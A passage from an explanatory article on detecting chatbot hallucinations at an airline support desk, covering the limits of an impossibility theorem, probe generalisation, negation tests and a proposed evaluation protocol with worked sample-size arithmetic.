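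They argue that detection should be even harder in practice, because their simplifications, such as error-free examples and unlimited computing power, favour the detector. That is a fair argument about a universal detector, but the theorem also requires a detector to do things that a support desk doesn't need.

The impossibility result is about whether a model ever hallucinates, while an operator wants to know whether a particular turn is wrong. In the same setting, a trivial rule works for a single statement, treating it as false until it appears among the true examples. This rule is eventually right in every possible world. It would be useless in practice because it would flag every true statement it hadn't yet seen, but it shows that the result doesn't apply to single statements.

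A support desk also faces far fewer possible worlds. If the airline's limit can only be 30, 60 or 90 days, a learner can choose the shortest limit that covers every accepted request so far, and it will eventually be right. A learner can also eventually be right with any other finite list of worlds. The desk's documents contain rules as well as examples, and a rule such as "no requests after travel" excludes a class of false statements. Employees can supply labelled errors, and the operator can tolerate a detector that is sometimes wrong.

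Nor does the theorem explain why the probes did badly on unfamiliar data, since they had learned from both correct and hallucinated answers.

### A test that would meet the objections

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with simple rules and linear probes, and testing it on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it. They also suggest checking that it handles negation, citing work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which negating the test sentences reduced the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to chance.

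An airline could combine these ideas in a test on its own chatbot:

1. Draw random turns from real conversations instead of simulated ones, and have two people label each turn against the official documents, with refusals in a separate category.
2. Train the detector on earlier conversations and fix its threshold. Then test it on later ones, including a topic left out of the training.
3. Score the same turns by length, topic and wording alone. *PARALLAX* treats a result as suspect if it is within 0.05 of the wording control's AUC.
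4. Report recall and the false positive rate for each topic at the chosen threshold, as well as the overall AUC.
5. Add a separate set of difficult cases, such as errors that the model makes with high certainty and pairs of answers that differ only by a "not".

Most of the effort goes into finding enough errors. The airline needs about 80 wrong turns to measure a recall of about 70% to within ten percentage points. If 5% of turns are wrong, people have to label about 1,600 randomly chosen turns to find that many.

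Labelling separate samples of flagged and unflagged turns takes less work but can leave the estimate of recall very uncertain. Suppose the detector flags 600 of 10,000 turns. People label 200 of the flagged turns and find 100 wrong, which implies about 300 correct flags in total. They also label 600 of the unflagged turns and find 12 wrong, which implies about 188 missed errors in total. The estimated recall is 300/488, or 61%. But with only 12 missed errors in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be between about 48% and 74%.
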